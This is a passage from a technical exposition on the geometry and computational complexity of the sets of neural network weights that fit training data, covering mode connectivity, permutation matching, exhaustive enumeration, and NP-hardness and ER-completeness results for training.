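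The network f(x) = abx has two weights and one example, and its perfect fits do form a one-dimensional curve. The network also shows why the theorem has to allow a small change to the data. If the target were 0 instead of 1, the condition would be ab = 0, and the solutions would be two lines that cross at the origin, which do not form a smooth curve. Changing the target from 0 to 0.01 makes the solutions a hyperbola again.

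The dimension is large for a network of realistic size. By this count, the set of perfect fits would have about half a million dimensions for a DenseNet (another type of image classifier) with a million weights, trained on the 50,000 images and ten categories of CIFAR-10. This is only a rough estimate, since such networks usually use ReLU, which the theorem doesn't cover because it has a corner at zero, and a loss function that never quite reaches zero.

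The single ReLU unit has a two-dimensional set of solutions, because the kink position and the scale can both vary. Subtracting the two examples from the three weights gives only one dimension, but the example at x = 0 only requires the unit to be off there, which is an inequality rather than an equation. If we change the target at x = 0 from 0 to 0.01, the unit has to be on at both inputs. Only the scale can then vary, and every solution computes max(0, 0.99x + 0.01). If we change the target to −0.01, there are no solutions.

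So a tiny change in the data can drastically change the set of perfect fits. The low-loss set is less fragile. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the summed squared error, it still contains all the original solutions after either change. It also has the full dimension of weight space, because if the loss is strictly below the tolerance, a small enough step in any direction keeps it there.

Cooper proved that, for activation functions similar to ReLU, a perfect fit exists if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. Most networks are much narrower than that, and *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) describes this narrower regime as less well understood than the very wide one.

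### Curved paths between trained networks

A surface of known dimension can still be in many separate pieces. In 2018, two groups independently tested whether separately trained networks lie in the same piece. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, first measured error along the straight line between two networks trained from different random starting weights. For VGG-16, an image network, test error on CIFAR-10 rose to 90 percent in the middle of the line, no better than guessing among the ten categories.

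They then looked for a path with one bend. They started with the bend at the midpoint of the segment. Then, many times over, they picked a random point on the path, measured the loss there, and moved the bend slightly in the direction that reduced it. This gave a path along which the training loss and test error were almost constant. Repeating the search with a different random seed gave another path. In one case, the two bends were 29.6 units apart in weight space, while the trained networks at the ends were 50 units apart.

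Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from chemistry that bends a chain of points away from regions of high loss. They connected ten trained networks for each architecture. A selection of their results, averaged over the paths:

| Network | Dataset | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest test error on the path |
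|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with one convolutional layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.5428 | 0.6381 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 0.0428 | 0.2978 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

Draxler and colleagues conjecture that the part of weight space below a certain low loss is one connected region. Whether their paths support this depends on the tolerance. For DenseNet-100, the whole path lies in the low-loss set at a tolerance of 0.003, but the middle of the path lies outside it at 0.001. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the peak loss along the path is about seven times the loss at the ends. The measured peaks are upper limits on the true barriers, because a better path might exist.

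In the later paper *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) connected many independently trained networks through low-loss regions with several dimensions, not only single paths. They built these regions from triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

Spare units help to explain why such connections exist. Draxler and colleagues describe how two units, A and B, can exchange roles if the layer has a third unit, C, that it doesn't need:

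1. Set C's incoming weights equal to B's, while C's outgoing weight is zero.
2. Gradually transfer B's outgoing weight to C. The two units compute the same thing, so the output stays constant.
3. B no longer affects the output, so change its incoming weights to match A's.
4. Transfer A's outgoing weight to B in the same way.
5. Change A's incoming weights to match C's, and transfer C's outgoing weight to A.

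A and B have now swapped places and C is spare again, without any change in the loss. In the small example that Draxler and colleagues use, without C, every path between the two arrangements passes through weights that misclassify at least one training example.

Theoretical results agree with this picture. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) studies a shallow ReLU network learning to reproduce another's outputs. If both have n units, there are exactly n! isolated best settings, one for each ordering of the units. If the learner has more units than the target, there are infinitely many best settings. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the permuted copies of a best setting join into one connected set once the network is wider than necessary. The proof assumes unlimited data, and the paper cites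 an example with a finite dataset where a two-layer ReLU network with spare units still has isolated best settings.

There are also proofs for finite data, but they require very wide networks. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that low-loss sets are connected if the first hidden layer has at least one more unit than there are training examples and the later layers get progressively narrower. For CIFAR-10, that means more than 50,000 units in that first layer.

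### Straight paths after matching the units

A straight segment between two low-loss networks may pass through weights with high loss just because their units are in a different order. Averaging the weights of a unit that detects edges with those of a unit that detects colors is unlikely to produce a useful unit. The barrier between two networks is the highest loss on the segment minus the average loss at its ends. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that reordering the units would remove the barrier between most networks that ordinary training finds.

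If the conjecture held fully, the problem would be much simpler, because the trained networks would lie in a single, roughly convex region and its permuted copies. To test it, Ainsworth and colleagues looked for the ordering of one network's units that brings its weights closest to those of the other. With two or more hidden layers, finding the best ordering for all layers together is NP-hard, and so is finding one guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the best. But finding the best ordering for one layer while the others stay fixed is easy, so they did this for each layer in turn and repeated the process until nothing improved, which took seconds to minutes.

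The barrier disappeared on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it disappeared for a ResNet-20 made 32 times wider than usual, but not for one of normal width. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it fell by 67 percent. Failing to find a suitable ordering does not show that none exists, and Ainsworth and colleagues call the conjecture "essentially impossible to disprove" for networks of realistic width.

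They did show that the conjecture can't hold for every pair of good networks. In their counterexample, the inputs are points in a square, and the label is plus in the upper left quarter. One small network checks the vertical coordinate in its first layer and the horizontal one in its second, and the other network does the reverse. The two compute the same function throughout the square, but none of the four orderings of the units gives a straight low-loss path between them. The conjecture is therefore about the networks that training tends to find, which may be a small part of the low-loss set.

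More recent tests cover a wider range of networks and complicate the interpretation. In transformers, the architecture behind language models, some weight matrices multiply each other directly, so inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the output unchanged. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, consider more symmetries than permutations alone and find straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and between image transformers. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) learns the aligning transformations by training and applies this approach to publicly available models with billions of weights.

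Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that very wide networks may not need matching. They averaged the weights of two ResNet-20 networks, each 32 times the usual width, without matching them first. The averaged network was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals, compared with 5.1 points after matching. Averaging also made the network less confident, so they had to rescale its outputs to make the loss barrier small. The effect disappeared when they weakened the weight decay.

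Their explanation is that the averaged network behaves like an ensemble, with outputs close to the average of the two original networks' outputs. If so, a straight low-loss path between two networks doesn't show that they are versions of the same solution, because they can compute different functions while the networks along the path compute blends of the two.

Pairs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because each pair of networks might have a suitable ordering even if no single choice of orderings works for all the networks together. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) gives evidence for an intermediate claim, that the same reordering works at matching stages of two training runs. It only conjectures the strongest claim, that a single choice works for all the networks, and only for sufficiently wide ones.

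### Why a connected set can still be unusable

For the linear translation model, one solution and the null space were enough to check whether all solutions gave the same output for any new phrase. Knowing whether a low-loss set is connected is not enough to check this. All perfect fits of f(x) = abx compute the same function, even though they form two separate pieces. The perfect fits of the single ReLU unit form one connected piece, but their outputs at x = 2 include every number from 2 upward.

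The same happens in trained networks. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of a network at one end of a low-loss path with those of a network 40 percent of the way along. This pair did as well as a pair made from the two independently trained networks at the ends, so the predictions had already changed substantially while the loss had barely changed. Networks can start to disagree about a new input anywhere along such a path, and a path covers only a tiny part of a set that may have hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

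Connectedness is also less useful than convexity for exploring the set. A connected set can still have narrow corridors that slow a random walk, which is one reason samplers struggle with posteriors that have many modes.

A full description would need much more than paths. Zhao and colleagues write that for non-linear networks it requires the complete set of symmetries, which is still unknown for many architectures, and an account of how the families of solutions those symmetries generate intersect. That would still cover only weight settings related by symmetry. The ReLU solutions with kinks at 0 and at 0.9 compute different functions, so no exact symmetry turns one into the other. Only solving by cases showed that both belong to the set.

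## Infinitely many weight settings, and why rounding them does not help

The single ReLU unit had a different solution for every kink position t from 0 up to 1. These positions form a continuum, so even an endless numbered list can't include them all. The same holds for any network whose weights can be any real number, so the enumeration algorithm can't even start on such a network.

The linear translation model also had infinitely many solutions, so their infinite number can't be the whole obstacle. Computers also store weights with limited precision. A 16-bit weight, for example, has at most 65,536 possible values. Every network that runs on a computer therefore belongs to a finite class, which the enumeration algorithm could in principle work through.

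### Counting the settings a computer can store

A network with 100 weights of 16 bits each takes 1,600 bits to specify, so it has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible settings, or more than 10⁴⁸¹. A computer checking a billion billion settings every second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10³⁶.

Denker and Wittner (1988), in *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required*, used this kind of count to estimate how many functions a network can compute. They imagined one copy of the network for every possible setting, with each training example eliminating the copies that get it wrong. If a setting takes B bits, the copies compute at most 2^B different functions. The true number is smaller because some copies compute the same function. Ten hidden units have 10! orderings, about 3.6 million or 2²², so ignoring their order reduces 2¹⁶⁰⁰ to about 2¹⁵⁷⁸. For some types of unit, reversing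 the signs of the weights going in and out also leaves the function unchanged, which reduces the count by another factor of 2¹⁰.

Coarser rounding reduces the number of settings much more. Denker and Wittner argue, as a rule of thumb, that the number of useful bits per weight grows only with the logarithm of the number of connections into a unit, because a weight far smaller than the others hardly affects the sum. At 4 bits per weight, the 100 weights have 2⁴⁰⁰ settings, about 10¹²⁰. Even at one bit per weight there are 2¹⁰⁰, and checking a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. Rounding reduces the number of values each weight can take, but the number of settings still grows exponentially with the number of weights.

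The data needed to pick out one function grows far more slowly than the list of functions. If every example eliminated half of the remaining functions, 1,600 examples would reduce 2¹⁶⁰⁰ functions to one. Elser and Lal (2026), in *Machine-learnable Sets*, derive a similar threshold for autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Under simplifying assumptions, if k bits specify the autoencoder and it compresses m-bit strings to n bits, about k/(m − n) examples contain enough information to determine it. With k = 6,000, m = 100 and n = 40, that is about 100 examples. But the formula gives no method for finding the autoencoder, and 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ candidates are too many to try.

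### Covering weight space with a grid

A list of rounded settings is only useful if it tells us about the real-valued settings in between. It does if the loss can't change much over short distances. The loss has a Lipschitz bound K if changing every weight by at most r changes the loss by at most Kr. We can then cover the low-loss set as follows:

1. Divide the allowed region of weight space into cubes of side s.
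2. Compute the loss at the center of each cube. Every weight in the cube is within s/2 of its value at the center, so the loss anywhere in the cube is within Ks/2 of the loss at the center.
3. Keep each cube whose center has a loss of at most the tolerance plus Ks/2.

The remaining cubes contain the entire low-loss set, and no point in them has a loss above the tolerance plus Ks.

For the network f(x) = abx with one example and both weights between 0 and 2, the loss (ab − 1)² has the Lipschitz bound K = 24. A spacing of s = 0.005 ensures that the loss exceeds the tolerance by at most 0.12. This spacing divides each weight's range into 400 parts, which gives 160,000 cubes. A laptop can check these in well under a second, but the same spacing gives about 10²⁶ cubes for ten weights and 10²⁶⁰ for a hundred. In general, covering d weights that range from 0 to 1 takes about (1/s)^d points.

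Skipping cubes that can't contain a solution does not always help. *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) analyzes a method that starts with large cubes, discards those that can't contain the target level, and divides the rest. For functions with a Lipschitz bound, the number of evaluations still grows like (1/ε)^d in the worst case, where ε is the accuracy and d is the number of weights. A plain grid has the same rate, and the paper proves that no deterministic method that only evaluates the function can improve on it. A function that is zero everywhere looks the same as one with a single narrow bump until an evaluation lands on the bump, so a method has to search the whole space. If the slope also changes smoothly, the exponent falls to d/2, and for smooth convex functions it falls to (d − 1)/2, but with 100 weights both are still about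 50.

This lower bound applies to methods that treat the loss as a black box. We know the formula for a network's loss, and a method that uses the formula might do better, as the null-space calculation did for linear models.

The formula also shows how fine the grid would have to be for a network. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (Ou and Bölcskei, 2024) considers networks with L layers of weights, at most W units per layer, and inputs between 0 and 1. If all weights lie between −1 and 1, changing each by at most r changes the output by at most L(W + 1)^L · r. For three layers of width 10, the multiplier of r is 3 × 11³ = 3,993, so guaranteeing that every output stays within 0.01 of its original value takes 19 binary digits after the point. For ten layers of width 100, the multiplier is about 10²¹, so it takes 77 digits. These are worst-case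 figures, and a real network may work well with much coarser weights, but without this guarantee.

With ten inputs and one output, the smaller network has 231 weights, and the 19-digit grid contains more than 10¹³⁹⁰ settings. Many of them may compute nearly the same function, so perhaps a much shorter list of functions would be enough. Ou and Bölcskei show that for large networks it would not be short either. They prove that, when width and depth are at least 60, any list that comes within ε of every function the networks can compute has a length whose logarithm is at least a constant times

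W²L · log((W + 1)^L / ε).

Rounding the weights gives a list whose length has a logarithm of the same order as the theorem's lower bound, so a better choice of functions can reduce that logarithm only by a constant factor. The list is exponentially long in the number of weights, which is roughly W²L. However, the theorem covers every function in the class, and the functions that fit a particular dataset might need a shorter list.

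### Counting behaviors instead of weights

If we only care about the labels a network gives to certain inputs, we can count all weight settings that produce the same labels as a single case. This makes the number of cases finite even with real-valued weights, but it may still be enormous. N yes-or-no inputs have 2^N possible combinations, and there are 2^(2^N) ways to label them all. That is 65,536 for N = 4 and 4.3 billion for N = 5. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) catalogs the functions that networks of three and four neurons can compute, but for functions of five inputs it switches from listing to sampling. Hertz, Krogh and Palmer calculate in their textbook on neural networks that with 30 yes-or-no inputs, more than 2 to the power of a billion functions fit 1,000 examples.

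No network of ordinary size can compute most of these functions. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane it is 3, because lines can separate the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but can't separate any four points in all sixteen. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label N inputs in at most (eN/d)^d ways, where e is about 2.718 and N is at least d. For a fixed d, this bound grows only as a power of N.

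For straight lines, this solves the problem of having infinitely many weight settings. If no three of 100 points lie on a line, straight lines can produce 9,902 of the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable labelings, according to the exact formula that Hertz and colleagues give. The lemma's bound is looser, at about 744,000. A computer could list either number of labelings.

For neural networks, the VC dimension grows with the number of weights. *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, by Cohn and Tesauro, uses the total number of weights as a low estimate of it. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a pool of 10,000 inputs, the lemma allows up to about 10¹⁴³⁴ labelings. This is only an upper bound, but the list really is long, because a VC dimension of 1,000 means that there is some set of 1,000 inputs to which the class can give all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labelings, or about 10³⁰¹. Even if the training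 data contain the labels of 900 of these inputs, 2¹⁰⁰ labelings of the other 100 still fit.

### Networks small enough to list

In *Constraints on Adaptive Networks for Modeling Human Generalization*, Pavel, Gluck and Henkle listed every solution for some very small networks of on-or-off units with real-valued weights. They counted two solutions as different only if some hidden unit responded differently to some training example, which made the list finite. With three hidden units, they found 62 solutions to the problem of telling whether three bits contain an odd number of ones.

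In another task, objects had four yes-or-no features, and the training data gave the category of 8 of the 16 possible objects. The smallest network that could learn these categories had two hidden units. It had 18 solutions, which produced 8 different categorizations of the other 8 objects. The number of solutions rose rapidly as Pavel and colleagues added hidden units, and for larger problems they only estimated how the solutions were distributed.

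Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, explored all the settings of small networks with binary weights. According to Hertz and colleagues, these networks had 9 to 11 inputs and had to decide whether a row of bits contained two or more separate clumps of ones. The full list allowed Schwartz and colleagues to predict how accuracy would improve with more data. If a network agrees with the correct function on a fraction g of all inputs, it fits p random examples with probability g^p. The average accuracy of the networks that fit is then approximately

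G(p) = (sum of g^(p+1) over all networks) / (sum of g^p over all networks).

For example, suppose one network in a million is perfect and the others are right half the time. After 20 examples, about one in a million of the others still fits, so perfect networks make up about half of those remaining, and the average accuracy is 76 percent. After 30 examples, nearly all the remaining networks are perfect.

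The predicted curves had the same shape as those that Schwartz and colleagues measured directly, though the numbers differed somewhat. But the curves describe an average over all networks that fit, and ordinary training may favor some of those networks over others. Cohn and Tesauro therefore tested trained networks. The theory predicts that error falls exponentially if there is a gap in accuracy between perfect networks and the next best, and in proportion to 1/p if there is none. Error fell exponentially when networks learned to take a majority vote of 50 binary inputs, and in proportion to 1/p on a similar task with real-valued inputs. However, their preliminary results suggested that the majority task had no gap, so the theory's explanation for the exponential fall may be wrong.

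Most other exhaustive studies concern the binary perceptron, a single unit with N weights that are each +1 or −1 (or, in some versions, 1 or 0). Its output depends on whether the weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. *Multifractality and percolation in the coupling space of perceptrons* reports searches of every setting for up to 30 weights, which at 30 means about a billion settings. The search used a Gray code, in which each setting differs from the last in only one weight, so updating the sums takes little work. Huang and Zhou (2010), in *Learning by random walks in the weight space of the Ising perceptron*, put the practical limit at about 25 weights. Making computers a thousand times faster would raise the limit by only ten weights.

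The pruning that worked for decision trees is much less effective here, because a perceptron's output depends on all its weights together. After a search has chosen 60 of 100 weights, the partial sum for a random example typically has a magnitude of about 8, and the other 40 weights can still move it by up to 40 in either direction. The search can therefore rule out few partial settings until it has chosen most of the weights.

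Searching near one solution for others doesn't work well either. Huang and Kabashima calculated in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses* (2014) that for random examples the solutions are typically isolated and far apart. There are also rarer regions where solutions are dense, and Bi and Zhou found in *Understanding the computational difficulty of a binary-weight perceptron* (2019) that two efficient algorithms usually end up there. So the solutions that are easiest to find can be unrepresentative of the full set.

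Zhou (2019), in *Active online learning in the binary perceptron problem*, studies how to discover a hidden setting of the weights by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. For up to 25 weights, Zhou stored the whole version space in a desktop computer's memory and chose each input so that half of the remaining settings gave one output and half gave the other. This identified the N hidden weights after N queries, the fewest possible, since each answer provides only one bit. For large N the version space is too big to store, and two approximate versions that do not need the full list took about 1.9N and 2.3N queries.

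Zhou's other method needs no list and at most about N + log₂N queries, for an odd number of weights:

1. Start with any input of +1s and −1s, and flip its entries one after another. By the time all of them have flipped, the weighted sum has changed sign.
2. The sum is always odd and each flip changes it by exactly 2, so at some point it passes between +1 and −1. Find that point by repeatedly halving the range of flips in which the output changes.
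3. From that point, flip one entry at a time, restoring it afterwards. The output changes only if that entry was pushing the sum toward its current sign, which reveals the weight.

For 1,001 weights, this takes about 1,011 queries, although there are 2¹⁰⁰¹ candidates. The method requires free choice of inputs and correct outputs from a perceptron of exactly this kind. It can then use the regular steps of the sum to eliminate vast numbers of candidates without examining them. Without such structure, a search faces a number of settings that doubles with every added bit, so making the class finite isn't enough to make it practical to search.

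## The computational complexity of deciding whether a fitting network exists

Finding out what the fitting networks agree on doesn't require listing weight settings. For a linear classifier, it was enough to add the new input to the data with the opposite label and check whether any line still fits. The same method works for neural networks, but checking for a fit is much harder.

### Unanimity as a training problem with no solution

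To check whether every network that fits the training data gives plus at a new input x, we add x to the data with the label minus. A network fits this larger set exactly when it fits the original data and gives minus at x, so every fitting network gives plus at x exactly when no network fits the larger set. If we instead consider all networks whose loss is within some tolerance, we search for weights that keep the loss on the original examples within that tolerance and give minus at x.

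Conversely, a program that checks unanimity could decide whether a fitting network exists by building up the training set one example at a time. It can add an example unless every network that fits the earlier examples gives the new one the opposite label. If it can add every example, some network fits them all. This takes one check per example, so a fast method for either problem would give a fast method for the other.

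A single network is enough to show that the fitting networks disagree on x, since anyone can run it on the training examples and on x. Showing that they all agree requires proving that a training problem has no solution, which is a claim about every setting of the weights.

### Training data that encode a puzzle

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if that number is at most some fixed power of the input's length. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. A problem that is both in NP and NP-hard is called NP-complete. Most theorists believe no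 polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-complete problems, but no one has proved this.

Judd (1988), in *On the complexity of loading shallow neural networks*, showed that "loading" a set of examples into a network of fixed architecture is NP-complete, even if the network only has to get 67 percent of the examples right. Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, proved that training is already hard for a network with two hidden units and one output unit. Each is a threshold unit, which is on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. A single threshold unit is a linear classifier, which is easy to train.

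A puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. A host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no group on a given list sits entirely at one table. If the list may include groups of three, this is an NP-complete problem known as set splitting. To turn it into training data, give the network one on-or-off input per guest. For three guests, with 1 and 2 as one group and 2 and 3 as the other, the data are:

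| Guests present | Label |
|---|---|
| Nobody | plus |
| Only guest 1, only guest 2, or only guest 3 | minus |
| Guests 1 and 2 | plus |
| Guests 2 and 3 | plus |

For simplicity, let the output be plus only when both hidden units, A and B, are on. (Blum and Rivest's output unit is also trainable, so a full proof has to handle other ways of combining A and B.) Any network that fits the data then gives a seating plan. The input for each guest alone is labeled minus, so at least one hidden unit is off for that input. The guest sits at table A if unit A is off, and at table B otherwise.

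No whole group can end up at table A. Unit A is on when nobody is present, so its threshold is below zero. It is off when any one guest from table A is present alone, so each of their weights is at or below that threshold. If a whole group were at table A, the sum of its members' weights would be lower still, so unit A would be off and the network would wrongly label the group minus. The same argument works for table B.

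Conversely, any valid seating plan gives weights that fit. Unit A gets a threshold of −1/2, a weight of −1 for each guest at table A, and, for every other guest, a weight equal to the total number of guests. Unit B gets the same threshold, and its weights follow the same rule for table B.

Every fitting network labels the new input "guests 1 and 3" minus, because a plus would mean that no two of the three guests share a table, which is impossible with only two tables. This is easy to see with three guests. With hundreds of guests and groups of three, checking whether all fitting networks give a new input the same label can be as hard as proving that no seating plan exists.

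Later work extended these results to other kinds of networks. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, proved that training is still NP-complete when the output of the two hidden units ramps between two flat levels instead of switching abruptly. Judd had found a fast method for some restricted shallow architectures and left open whether certain very regular deep ones were also easy to train. Síma (1994), in *Loading Deep Networks Is Hard*, proved that they are hard.

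Allowing some error can also make a problem harder. With a single ReLU unit, an exact fit is easy to find, because each positive target gives a linear equation and each zero target gives a linear inequality. *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (Doron-Arad, 2024) surveys results showing that minimizing the error is NP-hard when no exact fit exists.

### Real numbers and the class ER

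With real-valued weights, a "yes" answer can be hard to verify because an exact solution may need infinitely many digits. The existential theory of the reals, written ∃ℝ or ER, is the class of problems that ask whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. For example, the system xy = 1 and x² + y² ≤ 1 has no solution, because x² + y² is at least 2 whenever xy = 1.

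Problems with yes-or-no variables can also be written as polynomial equations over the real numbers, since x(x − 1) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1. ER therefore contains all of NP. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, say ER is probably larger than NP, though nobody has proved that the two differ. They also describe a counterpart class for claims that hold for all real numbers. The question of whether all fitting networks agree belongs to that class.

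Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that training is as hard as any problem in ER. They used training examples to force arithmetic relations between weights, in a network whose units simply pass on their weighted sums:

- **Inversion.** A hidden unit with incoming weight y and outgoing weight z turns an input of 1 into yz. An example that asks for the output 1 forces yz = 1, the same hyperbola as in the network f(x) = abx.
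- **Addition.** Three inputs reach one output along separate paths. Their first weights are u, v and w, and their second weights are all 1. An example that turns on all three inputs and asks for 0 forces u + v + w = 0.

Extra examples hold the second weights at 1, using the freedom to rescale each hidden unit. Multiplication needs nothing more, because sums and reciprocals give squares, and squares give products:

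x² = x + 1 / (1/(x − 1) − 1/x) and 4yz = (y + z)² − (y − z)².

A few examples can therefore force xy = 1 and x = y + 1. Then x² − x − 1 = 0, so x is either 1.618… (the golden ratio) or −0.618…. Both are irrational, so no fraction can fit the examples exactly, even though they contain only zeros and ones.

This proof relies on leaving out carefully chosen connections. If every unit were connected to every unit in the next layer, training this kind of network would reduce to a form of linear regression, which is easy. In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) proved ∃ℝ-completeness for a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs.

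They could not easily use the weights as variables, since many weight settings compute the same function. Instead, they used the slopes of the function itself:

1. For a network with one input, they place the examples so that a function with only four kinks can fit them in essentially one way, except that one segment can have different slopes. That slope is the variable.
2. A second input stretches this pattern into a stripe across the plane. Where several stripes cross, their contributions add up, so a single example at the crossing forces a linear relation between their slopes.
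3. The two outputs share the same hidden units, so their slopes can change only along the same lines. With only five such lines available, fitting both outputs forces the two slopes X and Y to satisfy XY = 1.

The third step requires a network with two outputs. With one output, we can rescale each hidden unit until its outgoing weight is 1 or −1. Given these signs and the activation pattern, the remaining conditions contain no products of unknown weights, so they are easy to check and training is in NP. With two outputs, each hidden unit has two outgoing weights, and rescaling can fix only one of them.

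Training is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two inputs, one output and one hidden layer, according to a proof by Froese and Hertrich that Bertschinger and colleagues cite. The problem gets easier only if we limit the number of hidden units as well as the number of inputs. An algorithm by Arora and colleagues tries every way to divide the examples between those that turn each hidden unit on and those that leave it off. Its running time is roughly the number of examples raised to a power, which is the number of units times the number of inputs. For ten units, two inputs and 1,000 examples, that is around 10⁶⁰ steps.

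Both ER proofs concern exact fits. The problem remains hard with a tolerance above zero, because one can add contradictory examples that force exactly that much error. But in practice a loss slightly above the best possible is usually good enough, and neither paper shows that reaching it is equally hard. Bertschinger and colleagues point to a method for approximate training that solves a linear program whose size grows linearly with the number of examples but exponentially with the size of the network.

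### An exact algorithm and its cost

There is an algorithm that answers every question in ER. Tarski showed that one can remove variables from a system of polynomial conditions without changing which values of the other variables are possible. This is called quantifier elimination. For example, "some real x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to "b² ≥ 4c", which does not contain x.

For neural networks, we would eliminate the weights. Take the single ReLU unit that maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, whose solutions all had the form max(0, x − t)/(1 − t), with t from 0 up to but not including 1. Removing t leaves the outputs y that a fitting network can give at each input x:

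- y = 0 if x ≤ 0
- 0 ≤ y ≤ x if x is between 0 and 1
- y = 1 if x = 1
- y ≥ x if x is above 1.

The fitting networks all give the same output exactly where this description allows only one value of y. For ReLU networks of any size, the same procedure would in principle find every output the fitting networks can produce at each new input.

In the version of this method that Schaefer and colleagues describe, removing one variable can take as many steps as the length of the formula raised to a power proportional to the number of other variables. The new formula can be that long too, and the next variable must then be removed from it. The total number of steps is polynomial if the number of variables is fixed, and at least exponential otherwise. For a formula of 1,000 symbols and the small network with 231 weights whose grid was too large to search, even an exponent of 231 would mean 10⁶⁹³ steps.

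Researchers can therefore solve only small real examples this way. Abrahamsen and colleagues give the example of finding the smallest square that can hold eleven unit squares. A fairly short formula can express the problem, but when they wrote, the side length was known only to lie between 3.788 and 3.878.

### Networks of a fixed size

If the architecture is fixed and only the data grow, the prospects look better, at least on paper. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, give an algorithm that finds the lowest possible squared error in polynomial time for any fixed-size ReLU network in which each hidden unit has only one outgoing connection. The network can have several layers and several outputs. The algorithm works as follows:

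1. Rescale the hidden units so that every outgoing weight is 1 or −1, and try all combinations of signs.
2. For each combination, go through the ways in which the units can divide the examples into on and off, starting with the first layer. Once the earlier layers are settled, the boundary for a later unit is linear within each group of examples that have followed the same path.
3. For each complete pattern, the remaining weights appear only linearly in the outputs, so finding the best ones is a convex problem. Keep the best result overall.

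With n inputs, w other units and D examples, the running time is D raised to a power proportional to n · w · 2ʷ, which is polynomial in D when n and w are fixed. But even for two inputs, three other units and 1,000 examples, n · w · 2ʷ is 48, so the algorithm would take about 10¹⁴⁴ steps if the constant of proportionality were 1, which is too many to be practical.

Most networks violate the condition on outgoing connections, but Brand and colleagues show that copying each hidden unit, with its incoming weights, once for every outgoing connection produces a network that meets it. This larger network has the same depth and can compute everything the original could. As with Khani and colleagues' relaxed translation models, unanimity in the larger class implies unanimity in the original one. The converse can fail because training may give the copies different incoming weights, and the larger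 network may then compute a function that the original can't.

Brand and colleagues call the complexity of training general ReLU networks of constant size a major open problem. Quantifier elimination seems to solve the problem for exact fits. A fixed network has a fixed number of weights, and its units have a fixed number of possible on-off patterns for each example, so the formula for an exact fit grows in proportion to the data. Eliminating a fixed number of weights from this formula takes polynomial time, though the exponent is enormous. Minimizing the total error is harder to express this way, because the error is summed over all the examples and the number of combinations of their patterns multiplies with each added example.

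### Activation functions that are not algebraic

Quantifier elimination works on polynomials. It can handle ReLU, which splits into polynomial cases, but not the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which contains the exponential function. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that may combine sigmoid units with linear ones and may hold some weights fixed. It proves that an algorithm for deciding whether such a network has fitting weights would also decide every ER-type question that includes the exponential function, and vice versa. Tarski asked whether such an algorithm exists, and the paper describes the question as open since the 1950s.

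For networks with sine units, no algorithm can decide for every training set whether a fitting network exists. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, so training data can encode equations whose unknowns must be whole numbers. No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution.

Fitting weights, if they exist, can still be found when the loss only has to be strictly below some tolerance. A program can try every combination of fractions as weights, one after another. If a solution exists, small enough changes to it are also solutions, so the program will eventually reach one. If none exists, the program runs forever. It can therefore confirm that fitting networks give different outputs at a new input, but it can never confirm that they all give the same output.

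### Weights with a limited number of digits

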